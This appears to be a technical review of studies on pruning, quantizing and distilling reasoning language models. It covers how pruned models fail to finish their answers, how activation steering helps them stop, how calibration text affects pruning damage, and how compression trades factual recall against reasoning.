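The researchers pruned six reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, without retraining them. Four were distilled from R1, and two were OpenThinker3 models. The main experiments used SparseGPT, calibrated on each model's own solutions, with extra weight on the steps that most affected whether the answer was right. The researchers tested the models on 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems, the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 95 easy or medium LiveCodeBench problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

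The table covers problems that the unpruned model had solved, to separate a loss of ability from a failure to finish. It shows, as percentages, what happened to those answers after pruning in the 7-billion-parameter R1 student.

| Test | Sparsity | Correct | Unfinished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50% | 92 | 4 | 4 |
| | 60% | 78 | 17 | 5 |
| | 70% | 26 | 67 | 7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50% | 64 | 18 | 18 |
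| | 60% | 44 | 28 | 28 |
| | 70% | 13 | 73 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50% | 65 | 11 | 24 |
| | 60% | 25 | 48 | 27 |
| | 70% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On MATH-500, unfinished answers rose from 3.8% to 16.8% as sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, while wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The 14-billion-parameter student followed the same pattern. On AIME 2025, the smaller student's wrong answers rose as much as its unfinished ones, while the larger student's wrong answers fell. Neither change is strong evidence, because the test has only 30 problems.

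Some of these losses are not caused by pruning, because a model that samples tokens randomly will not solve exactly the same problems on every run. At 10% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter student's overall MATH-500 accuracy was almost unchanged, but it repeated only 93.3% of the original model's correct answers. The 91.7% it repeated at 50% sparsity therefore reflects very little damage from pruning.

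At 60% sparsity, 93.5% of the student's finished answers were correct. This figure overstates how well its reasoning survived pruning, because models are more likely to finish easy problems. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy among finished answers fell from 73% at 50% sparsity to 48% at 60%.

### Four times as many tokens

Nguyen and colleagues also let unfinished attempts on AIME 2025 continue to 65,536 tokens. At 60% sparsity, only 10 of the 7-billion-parameter student's 68 unfinished attempts then finished, and none was correct. At 70% sparsity, none of the 97 unfinished attempts finished. The extra tokens produced no correct answers because the models were stuck.

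At 50% sparsity, however, the model finished 36 of its 51 unfinished attempts under the higher limit, but nearly all of those answers were wrong, and accuracy rose only from 30.0% to 30.8%. The unpruned model finished 20 of its 24 unfinished attempts, all with wrong answers. Most of these problems were probably too hard for the student with or without pruning, so its unfinished answers on AIME are weak evidence of hidden ability.

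### Recognising the end of a solution

Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish thinking and begin their answer. To test whether pruning had damaged this step, the researchers replayed correct solutions from the unpruned model through each pruned version and measured the probability of the marker at the point where the unpruned model had written it.

| Sparsity | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, MATH-500 | 14B, AIME 2025 | 14B, MATH-500 |
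|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 60% | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.907 |
| 70% | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.130 |

Up to 60% sparsity, the marker was typically the most probable next token. At 70%, it usually ranked a few places lower but was still far more probable there than earlier in the solution.

In the replay test, the unpruned model wrote everything before the marker, including the conclusion. The test therefore shows that a moderately pruned model can recognise a finished solution, but not that it can write one. At 70% sparsity, for example, OpenThinker3-7B still gave the marker an average probability of 0.58 on MATH-500, but it left 99% of its own solutions unfinished.

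Another experiment tests stopping more directly. Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned model the beginning of a correct solution, including the right answer, and let it write the rest. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter student ran out of tokens in 2% of these continuations at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60% and 65% at 70%. Because the model already had the answer, an inability to solve the problem cannot explain these failures. This is the best evidence that pruning damages stopping separately from reasoning.

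### Measuring repetition

The researchers suspected that pruned models were going round in circles, and measured this in two ways. The first used points where the unpruned model had begun a paragraph with a word such as "wait" or "hmm" and then written something new. They compared the probability of that new paragraph with the probability of repeating the previous one, over the first 32 tokens:

Δ = log P(repeat) − log P(new)

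On AIME 2025, Δ for the 7-billion-parameter student rose from −15.3 without pruning to −9.6 at 60% sparsity and −5.0 at 70%. The new paragraph was about four million times as probable as the repeat in the unpruned model, and about 150 times as probable in the model at 70% sparsity. Part of this change comes from the test's design, because the unpruned model wrote the new paragraphs and almost any change to its weights would make them less probable.

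The second measure avoids this problem by using the pruned models' own continuations of the partial solutions described above. A paragraph counted as repetitive if it and some earlier paragraph had at least half of their combined eight-word sequences in common. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter student's chance of following a new paragraph with a repetitive one rose from 2.6% without pruning to 6.4% at 60% sparsity. Its chance of following one repetitive paragraph with another rose from 2.9% to 32.7%.

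Pruning clearly made the text more repetitive, but these figures do not describe a model that repeats itself word for word most of the time. If a share r of paragraphs is repetitive, then

r = 0.327r + 0.064(1 − r)

which gives r = 0.087, or about one paragraph in eleven. The measure may miss some loops, because a paragraph of fewer than eight words contains no eight-word sequence and a model can also repeat an argument in new words.

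### Steering a model towards its answer

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the failure without changing any weights. Their method, termination-guided activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it generates text.

To find these numbers, they again started from partial solutions that already contained the right answer. They had a pruned model continue each one many times and separated the continuations that ended from those that ran out of tokens. For each starting point, they averaged the internal states in each group and subtracted the second average from the first. They then averaged these differences over all the starting points. Because both groups began with the same text, the subtraction should largely cancel out the problem's content and leave a direction associated with finishing.

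At one chosen layer, the software then changes the internal state h at every token:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction, scaled to the usual size of the states at that layer, and α sets the strength. A single direction per model works at every level of sparsity. Directions computed from the 7-billion-parameter student at 50%, 60% and 70% sparsity had cosine similarities of at least 0.87 on MATH-500, where 1 means an identical direction. When the researchers shuffled the "finished" and "unfinished" labels, the average similarity was about 0.4. They chose α for each pruned model on separate mathematics problems.

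Steering along this direction affected whether the model stopped. At 60% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter student finished 34.2% of its LiveCodeBench answers without steering, 57.9% with α = 2, and 1.8% with the direction reversed (α = −2).

The gains in accuracy were smaller. Across all six models and three tests, steering raised average accuracy at 60% sparsity by 3.7 points and shortened answers by 12.3%. It also raised the unpruned models' accuracy by 1.6 points, so some of the benefit is unrelated to pruning. On AIME 2025, steering raised the 7-billion-parameter student's completion rate at 60% sparsity from 43.3% to 54.2%, but its accuracy stayed at 22.5%.

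A comparison with reruns shows that steering helped the pruned models finish without making their reasoning more accurate. At 60% sparsity on MATH-500, steering turned between 25.8% and 44.2% of unfinished attempts into correct answers, depending on the size of the R1 student, while rerunning the unsteered models with another random seed did so for 17.1%. Among attempts that had ended with a wrong answer, steering corrected 31.2% and rerunning corrected 31.9%.

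### How much reasoning survived

At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7-billion-parameter student's unfinished MATH-500 attempts already contained the right answer, which is evidence that some of its ability survived pruning. A program found these answers by searching for values that matched the right answer in sentences with words such as "thus" or "the answer". Its results agreed with those of a language model judge on 96% of 250 samples, so few of the matches are likely to be coincidences.

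A model that writes the right answer once has not necessarily solved the problem. It may have stated other answers just as firmly, or later rejected the right one. A grader who has the solution can pick out the right answer, but the model has to choose without it.

The researchers estimated how accurate the models would be if every unfinished attempt that stated the right answer counted as correct. They also tested a method that cut the reasoning off after 8,192 tokens and made the model answer immediately. The table compares the estimate and the cutoff method with steering and retraining. All figures are percentages of the MATH-500 problems.

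| Student, sparsity | Unpruned | Pruned | Stated answers counted | Forced to answer | Steered | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 60% | 75.2 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 30.9 | 37.8 |
| 7B, 60% | 85.1 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 7B, 70% | 85.1 | 21.9 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| 14B, 60% | 88.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 79.0 |
| 14B, 70% | 88.4 | 15.7 | 33.0 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 58.0 |

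Counting the stated answers would recover about a third of the 7-billion-parameter student's loss at 60% sparsity (5.0 of 14.9 points), but only about an eighth of the 14-billion-parameter student's loss. Most of the loss therefore came from attempts in which the model had not clearly reached the right answer.

The estimated gain of 5.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter student corresponds to about 23% of the unfinished attempts, less than the 41.4% figure would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues describe their counting rule in two ways, and the estimate is probably based on the stricter one, which requires an explicit final answer. Counting all 41.4% would raise accuracy to about 79% and recover three-fifths of the loss.

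Forcing an answer is a fairer test, because the model has to choose one. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 75.0%, close to its lower estimate, and the other students also scored within about two points of their lower estimates. This is good evidence that the models could often use the answers they had reached. On AIME 2025 at 60% sparsity, with a cut-off of 16,384 tokens, forcing an answer did not improve the 7-billion-parameter student's score and raised the larger student's by less than a point.

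Neither method gives a firm upper limit on what survived pruning. A model caught in a loop may never reach an answer it could otherwise have found. At 60% sparsity, steering raised the 14-billion-parameter student slightly above the estimate.

Retraining recovered more accuracy than steering under heavy pruning. The researchers trained small adapters that could change only the surviving weights, using correct solutions written by the unpruned 14-billion-parameter student. At 60% sparsity, this raised that student's LiveCodeBench accuracy from 37.6% to 51.8%, compared with 42.9% for steering, but it was still far below the original 73.2%. The training solutions were all mathematical, so the student is unlikely to have relearned programming from them. More likely, pruning had disrupted skills that adjusting the remaining weights could partly restore. The smaller students trained on the larger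 student's solutions, so some of their gain may come from learning from a stronger model.

### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

Developers can also reduce the damage during pruning by choosing better calibration text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, argue that the usual calibration text suits models that read long prompts and write short replies, while reasoning models do the opposite. If a problem takes 100 tokens to state and 5,000 to solve, about 98% of the activations come from text the model generated. Calibrating on prompts alone preserves each layer's output only on the other 2%.

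Their method, reasoning-aware compression, first has the unpruned model solve the calibration problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each. It then minimises the error over both kinds of token:

Σ (prompt tokens) ‖(W − Ŵ)xₜ‖² + Σ (generated tokens) ‖(W − Ŵ)xₜ‖²

Here xₜ denotes the activations entering the layer at token t. The pruning algorithm does not change. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy after SparseGPT removed half the weights, using a million calibration tokens from each source.

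| Model | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 94.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 95.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

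Calibrating on the model's own reasoning helped most where pruning had done the most harm, and it also prevented much of the rambling. The unpruned 7-billion-parameter student took 23 minutes to complete the test. Pruned versions took 135 minutes after calibration on web text, 116 after calibration on problems alone, and 35 after calibration on the model's own reasoning.

Lucas and colleagues found direct support for this explanation when they compared the pruned models' internal states with the original model's on new problems. The models calibrated on prompts matched the original slightly better while reading the problem, but those calibrated on reasoning matched it better while writing the solution.

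The reasoning can come from a model other than the one being pruned. At 50% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy was 87.6% with the 14-billion-parameter student's solutions and 90.0% with its own, a difference that could be chance. At 40% sparsity, it did slightly better with the larger model's solutions. The approach also worked with Wanda, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 50% sparsity from 81.4% with problems alone to 87.8%.

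Better calibration did not fix the failure to stop. Nguyen and colleagues pruned the 7-billion-parameter student with this method and tested it on AIME 2025. At 50% sparsity, it finished 32.5% of its attempts and solved 24.2% of the problems, while the unpruned model solved 42.5%. At 60% sparsity, it finished 1.7% and solved none. Their token limit was half that of Lucas and colleagues, but the contrast with 90.0% on MATH-500 suggests that much of the damage did not show up on the easier test.

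Longer answers can also cancel out the speed gained from pruning. Lucas and colleagues zeroed two of every four weights in the 14-billion-parameter student's feed-forward layers. On suitable chips, the model wrote 22% more tokens per second, but its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.6%. Answers 22% longer would use up the gain in speed. Lowering the token limit can help. With scattered zeros at 40% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter student took 25% longer than the original to complete MATH-500 under a limit of 32,768 tokens. Under a limit of 8,192, the two took almost the same time and scored 89.8% and 90.4%.

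## Facts and reasoning when DeepSeek-R1 is compressed three ways

The experiments on pruned reasoning models tested mathematics and programming, but not factual knowledge. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested both facts and reasoning after quantizing, distilling and pruning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They concluded that the number of weights matters more for remembering facts than for reasoning. Larger models do seem to hold more facts, but in the study's results, coarse quantization, which keeps every weight, harmed factual answers about as much as removing half the weights did.

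### R1, its students and four tests

The factual test was MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. The models had to answer from memory. An exact match means the answer agrees with the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The other three tests need little outside knowledge. AIME 2024 tests mathematics. In FOLIO, the model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some statements. In Temporal Sequences, it uses a timeline of a person's day to work out when they could have been free.

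The table gives percentage scores for R1, two quantized versions of it, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student with and without further compression.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| R1, 2.51 bits | 76.7 | 17.0 | 24.4 |
| R1, 1.58 bits | 66.7 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama student, 70B | 65.6 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| Student, 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
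| Student, 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Student, half pruned with SparseGPT | 23.3 | 6.7 | 13.5 |

Zhang and colleagues ran each of the three versions of R1 once and each student model three times. Their MuSiQue sample had 100 questions. The 2.51-bit version solved only one more AIME problem than the original R1.

The quantized versions of R1 came from Unsloth, whose method varies the precision across the network. In the 2.51-bit version, about 88% of the weights have that precision, while the embedding matrix has four bits per weight and the output matrix has six. At 1.58 bits, R1's 671 billion weights take up roughly 130 gigabytes, close to the 140 gigabytes that the Llama student needs in BF16. The 1.58-bit R1 and the Llama student scored within about a point of each other on AIME and on exact match, so neither quantization nor distillation was clearly better at that size.

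### Collapse points under pruning

Zhang and colleagues then pruned the Llama student in steps to find where its score on each test collapsed, which roughly means fell by more than half. Each score comes from one run.

| Sparsity | MuSiQue, exact match | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
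| 50% | 6 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

The MuSiQue score collapsed between 30% and 40% sparsity, AIME between 40% and 50%, and Temporal Sequences between 60% and 70%. FOLIO declined more gradually. A developer who tested only Temporal Sequences would have judged the model almost intact at 50% sparsity, although it had lost more than half of its AIME score.

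Temporal Sequences offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 15.6% at 70% sparsity, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues found that collapsed models typically repeated a sentence or a longer passage until they ran out of tokens.

The early drop on MuSiQue, from 14% to 6%, is a difference of eight questions. It is probably real, because F1 also fell, from 21.4% to 13.8%, but it overstates how many facts the model lost. If each question requires two facts and the model recalls each independently with probability p, it answers p² of the questions correctly. Under that assumption, p fell from 37% to 24%, so the model would have lost about a third of its facts while its score fell by more than half.

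The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did not follow the same order. Its MuSiQue F1 was 9.4% before pruning and 9.3% at 50% sparsity, while its AIME score fell from 66.7% to 30.0%. Its MuSiQue score had little room to fall, since its exact match never rose above 5%.

### Whether facts depend more on the number of weights

Zhang and colleagues base one of their main arguments on a comparison of these two students. The Qwen model averaged 82.2% on the three reasoning tests and the Llama model 81.8%, but their exact-match scores on MuSiQue were 2.7% and 13.3%. The Llama model has more than twice as many weights, and it also comes from a different company and was trained on different text, which may have better covered the facts needed for MuSiQue.

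Comparisons within a model family are fairer and support the claim. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student had 64% of the larger Llama student's AIME score but only 21% of its MuSiQue F1. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student had 73% of the larger Qwen student's AIME score and 33% of its F1. The starting models still differed in more than size, since the small Qwen student began as a mathematics model and the large Llama student as an instruction-tuned one.

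These results don't show that distillation removed facts. The Llama student never contained R1's weights, and most of its knowledge presumably comes from Llama's own pretraining. Measuring a loss would require the student's score before distillation, which is missing here, as it was for ACBench.

Pruning and quantizing the same student avoids these problems. The table shows the share of the 70-billion-parameter student's scores that remained after each method. GPTAQ is a newer variant of GPTQ, and AlphaPruning removes more weights from some layers than from others.

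| Compression | Weights kept | AIME score kept | MuSiQue F1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | All | 102% | 84% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | All | 71% | 55% |
| 3-bit GPTAQ | All | 83% | 61% |
| SparseGPT | Half | 36% | 63% |
| AlphaPruning | Half | 41% | 57% |

Three-bit quantization hurt MuSiQue more than AIME, while pruning hurt AIME more than MuSiQue. This is the opposite of what would happen if facts depended on the number of weights and reasoning did not. With 100 questions, the differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods, but they don't suggest that quantization protected facts by keeping every weight.

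Zhang and colleagues also gave the two smallest students retrieved passages relevant to each question. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's F1 rose from 3.6% to 13.5%, above the 11.0% that the 32-billion-parameter student achieved from memory. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the smaller model lacked facts but could still combine those it was given. However, the larger student did not get passages, so the test cannot show that the two models combine facts equally well. Even with passages, the smaller student's exact match was only 2%.

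A better test of the general idea is to train models that differ only in size. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, did this with mixture-of-experts models, the design R1 also uses. These models contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them, so developers can add weights without adding computation per token. With a fixed training budget, models with more weights did better on memorisation tasks. Reasoning depended on computation per token and on having enough training text per weight. This supports the view that size limits how many facts a model can learn, though it does not show the effect of removing weights after training.

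*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) instead reduced computation by lowering the number of experts that each token uses in trained models. When Qwen3-30B-A3B used two experts rather than its usual eight, it kept 60.4% of its score on knowledge questions but only 13.5% of its score on mathematics and code. Reasoning was the least robust ability in eight of the nine models at the most aggressive settings, which fits the finding that reasoning depends on computation per token. However, the knowledge questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses may account for part of the 60.4%.

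### Guessing, rare facts and answers a model can't produce

Guessing also affects the result that most directly contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation and found that compressed models largely kept their factual knowledge while their reasoning degraded. They calculated that Llama 3.1 8B retained 84% of its knowledge and 40% of its reasoning after Wanda removed half its weights.

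The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a simple ratio of scores includes lucky guesses in retained ability. For the two tests with four options, the last column below gives the ratio after subtracting from each score the 25 points expected from guessing.

| Test | Before pruning | After pruning | Simple ratio | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66% | 43% |
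| GPQA-Diamond, reasoning | 33.3 | 23.3 | 70% | 0% |
| GSM8K, reasoning | 76.8 | 19.5 | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500, reasoning | 30.2 | 7.6 | 25% | 25% |

GSM8K and MATH-500 need no correction because the model has to write its own answer. The correction narrows the gap between knowledge and reasoning here but doesn't close it. It makes almost no difference for another model, a version of Llama whose developers removed half its layers and then trained it to match the original. That model scored 60.9% on MMLU but only 30.0% on GSM8K.

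In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) argue that such differences in scoring explain much of the disagreement between studies. They recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities are most fragile, correcting for guessing or comparing abilities within one answer format. Nine of the rankings weakened, disappeared or reversed.

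In their own experiments, they damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT and quantization with GPTQ. They asked the models for national capitals and answers to science questions, and counted how often each answer appeared in a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. Among the questions a model got right before it was damaged, it tended to lose those with rare answers first. The typical rank correlation between how common an answer was and how long the model kept it was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. The figure for capitals used the number of times the country and its capital appeared together. The same pattern held under each kind of damage, including GPTQ, which removes no weights.

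Whether a test makes factual memory look fragile depends partly on which facts it covers. In Wang and Bagci's study, capitals of well-known countries were among the most durable items. Scores on MuSiQue may have collapsed early because its questions call for more obscure facts, though nobody has checked this. Wang and Bagci limit their conclusions to short answers. Longer tasks did not rank consistently in the order of fragility, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

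A compressed model may also miss an answer that it can still produce but no longer ranks first. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions in several languages. When the model always chose its most probable next token, pruning reduced its accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when it sampled ten random answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

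In many of the failures, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list. The first token of that answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking. Adding one example question and answer to the prompt narrowed the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili, although the example may also have clarified the expected format. Recovery was much rarer in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the knowledge may have been lost. Exact match on MuSiQue cannot distinguish lost facts from facts the model still knows but fails to produce, so the pruned Llama student may still have known some of the facts it seemed to lose.

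### A controlled test of distillation

Testing whether distillation itself favours reasoning over facts requires training the same model on the same text with and without a teacher. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in September. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text.

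The students were 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, and their teachers were instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some students started with random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The mid-training students started from a checkpoint that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. Both groups used the same mixture of data and minimised

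L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KL

L_CE is the usual training error, −log of the probability that the student gives to the actual next token. L_KL is either forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), or reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher). The teacher has no influence when α = 0, and the student learns only from the teacher when α = 1.

For students that started from random weights, a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no setting matched ordinary training on recall. The table gives averages over six reasoning tests and three recall tests for students of the 7-billion-parameter teacher, with α = 0.5 for forward and reverse KL. The last two columns show the same students after post-training. Switch distillation is the researchers' own method.

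| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Recall | Reasoning, post-trained | Recall, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.5 | 27.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Average recall rose under every method in the table, so these students did not forget facts overall, but they learned new ones more slowly. Forward KL raised recall by 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for ordinary training.

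### Why an uncertain teacher slows the learning of facts

He and colleagues traced the slower learning to the teacher's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The teachers' entropy was lower on mathematics and instruction-following data than on web pages or Wikipedia. Their predictions were also correct more often when their entropy was low.

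The researchers then divided the recall-test questions into five equal groups by the 7-billion-parameter teacher's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. After 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group with the lowest teacher entropy and 5% in the group with the highest. Most of the facts the student still had to learn in mid-training were therefore ones on which the teacher was uncertain too.

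Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability s and the teacher gives it t. Leaving out the temperature setting that the researchers also used, each step of training pushes the student towards the correct answer with a strength of

ordinary training: 1 − s

forward KL: (1 − α)(1 − s) + α(t − s)

When s is 0.10 for a fact and α is 0.5, ordinary training pushes the student toward the right answer with a strength of 0.90. Under distillation, the push is 0.875 with a confident teacher that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, but 0.475 with an unsure teacher that gives it 0.15. If the teacher gave it 0.05, the teacher's part of the objective would lower the student's probability for the right answer. In the experiment, the push for the most uncertain facts was about half as strong under distillation as under ordinary training.

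Distillation helped recall when the student started from random weights because such a student still has all the easy facts to learn, and the teacher is confident about those. A general lack of knowledge in the teacher is unlikely to explain the mid-training result, since the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 75.8% on TriviaQA, a test of recall, while the student started mid-training at 52.5%.

Switch distillation uses the teacher only on tokens where the teacher is confident. In each batch, the student learns from the teacher through reverse KL on the 20% of tokens with the lowest teacher entropy, and trains in the ordinary way on the other 80%. The method averages the loss over each group separately, so each distilled token counts four times as much as an ordinary one.

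Choosing the distilled tokens at random lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8, so selecting tokens by the teacher's certainty accounts for much of the benefit. Giving every token equal weight lowered reasoning by 5.4 points but raised recall by about one point. With equal weights, recall would match that of ordinary training and reasoning would still be about 13 points higher, which suggests that most of the trade-off is avoidable.

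After post-training, the switch-distilled student was also slightly ahead of the ordinary student on recall, partly because it had lost only 1.1 points during that stage, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary student.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a 360-million-parameter student from the SmolLM2 family, but they did not test students above 1 billion parameters. The explanation doesn't apply directly to R1's students because DeepSeek trained them on R1's written answers, and the training objective did not include R1's uncertainty about each token. The experiment still shows that distillation can favour reasoning over facts when the number of weights stays the same.

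### Distilled students copy less of their training text

In January 2026, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues reported in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* that distilled students also memorise less of their training text. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages from the web, once in the ordinary way and once by matching the probabilities of a 12-billion-parameter teacher. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The ordinary model memorised 0.17% of passages, the student 0.07% and the teacher 0.33%.

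Their explanation resembles that of He and colleagues. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the next token a high probability even in passages that are hard to predict. Matching a teacher's probabilities lets the model stay uncertain about those passages. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the ordinarily trained model, so it had not simply learned less.

Training a student on text written by the teacher, which is closer to what DeepSeek did, produced the same overall rate of 0.07%. But this student reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not, while the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reproduced 18. These results concern word-for-word copying, which developers often want to reduce to protect privacy. A model can know a person's birthplace without being able to recite the web page that mentions it,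 so the lower rate is not evidence that distilled students know fewer facts.

### Finding the most important weight matrices

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the weights that matter most to reasoning, because a developer could store those at higher precision. They focused on the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, which has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. In the feed-forward part, the "up" and "gate" matrices each expand the input into a longer list of numbers, the layer combines the two lists, and the "down" matrix shrinks the result back to the original length.

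To rank the matrices, the researchers first had GPT-4o mark passages in 120 answers where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tried an example or recalled knowledge. For each matrix, they averaged its outputs over the passages showing one behaviour and subtracted its average output over the full text. The result is a direction u associated with that behaviour, much like the direction that Nguyen and colleagues used to make pruned models finish. They then calculated

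importance ≈ | average of u · ∂L/∂a |

Here a is the matrix's output and L is the model's error in predicting the marked passage. The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how the error changes when the output changes very slightly. A matrix scores highly if shifting its output slightly along u would change the error a lot.

The up matrix in the final layer scored highest for all four behaviours. It also stood out in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, and it ranked first or second for every behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model distilled from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The original Llama 3.1 8B had no such peak, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that distillation had created it.

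They checked the ranking by rounding one matrix at a time to three bits and leaving the rest of the model alone:

| Matrix rounded | Rank | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Layer 32, up | Highest overall | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Layer 32, gate | Second in its layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Layer 32, value | Lowest in its layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
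| Layer 31, up | Second among up matrices | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Layer 1, up | Lowest among up matrices | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Rounding the top-ranked matrix, which holds 0.7% of the weights, lowered the average by 16.3 points. Most of the other results fit the ranking, but the result for the first layer's up matrix does not. It ranked last among the 32 up matrices, yet rounding it lowered the average by 14.7 points and lowered the AIME score more than rounding any other matrix in the table.

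Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to random variation. They noticed more gibberish in the answers after rounding the final-layer matrix, and they ran three more comparisons on AIME:

| Model and precision | Final-layer up matrix rounded | First-layer up matrix rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama student, 4 bits | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama student, 5 bits | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen student, 3 bits | 16.7 | 46.7 |

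The final-layer matrix mattered more each time, although the gap at five bits is a single problem. The scores are noisy, since the first-layer matrix seemed to do more harm at five bits than at four, but a fall from 42.2% to 6.7%, or from about 13 problems to two, is a lot to attribute to chance. Another possibility is that the ranking misses some kinds of damage, because it estimates the effect of a very small change and three-bit rounding is a large one. Errors in the first layer also pass through 31 more layers before they reach the output.

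### Keeping a few weights at full precision

Comparing importance scores before and after four-bit quantization suggested that AWQ and GPTQ do the most harm to the final layer and to the gate matrices in other layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore quantized the 8-billion-parameter Llama student to three bits with AWQ and restored the final layer's three feed-forward matrices, about 2% of all weights, to 16 bits.

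| 3-bit AWQ | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average | MuSiQue, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.0 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Final-layer feed-forward matrices at 16 bits | 16.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 52.6 | 1 |

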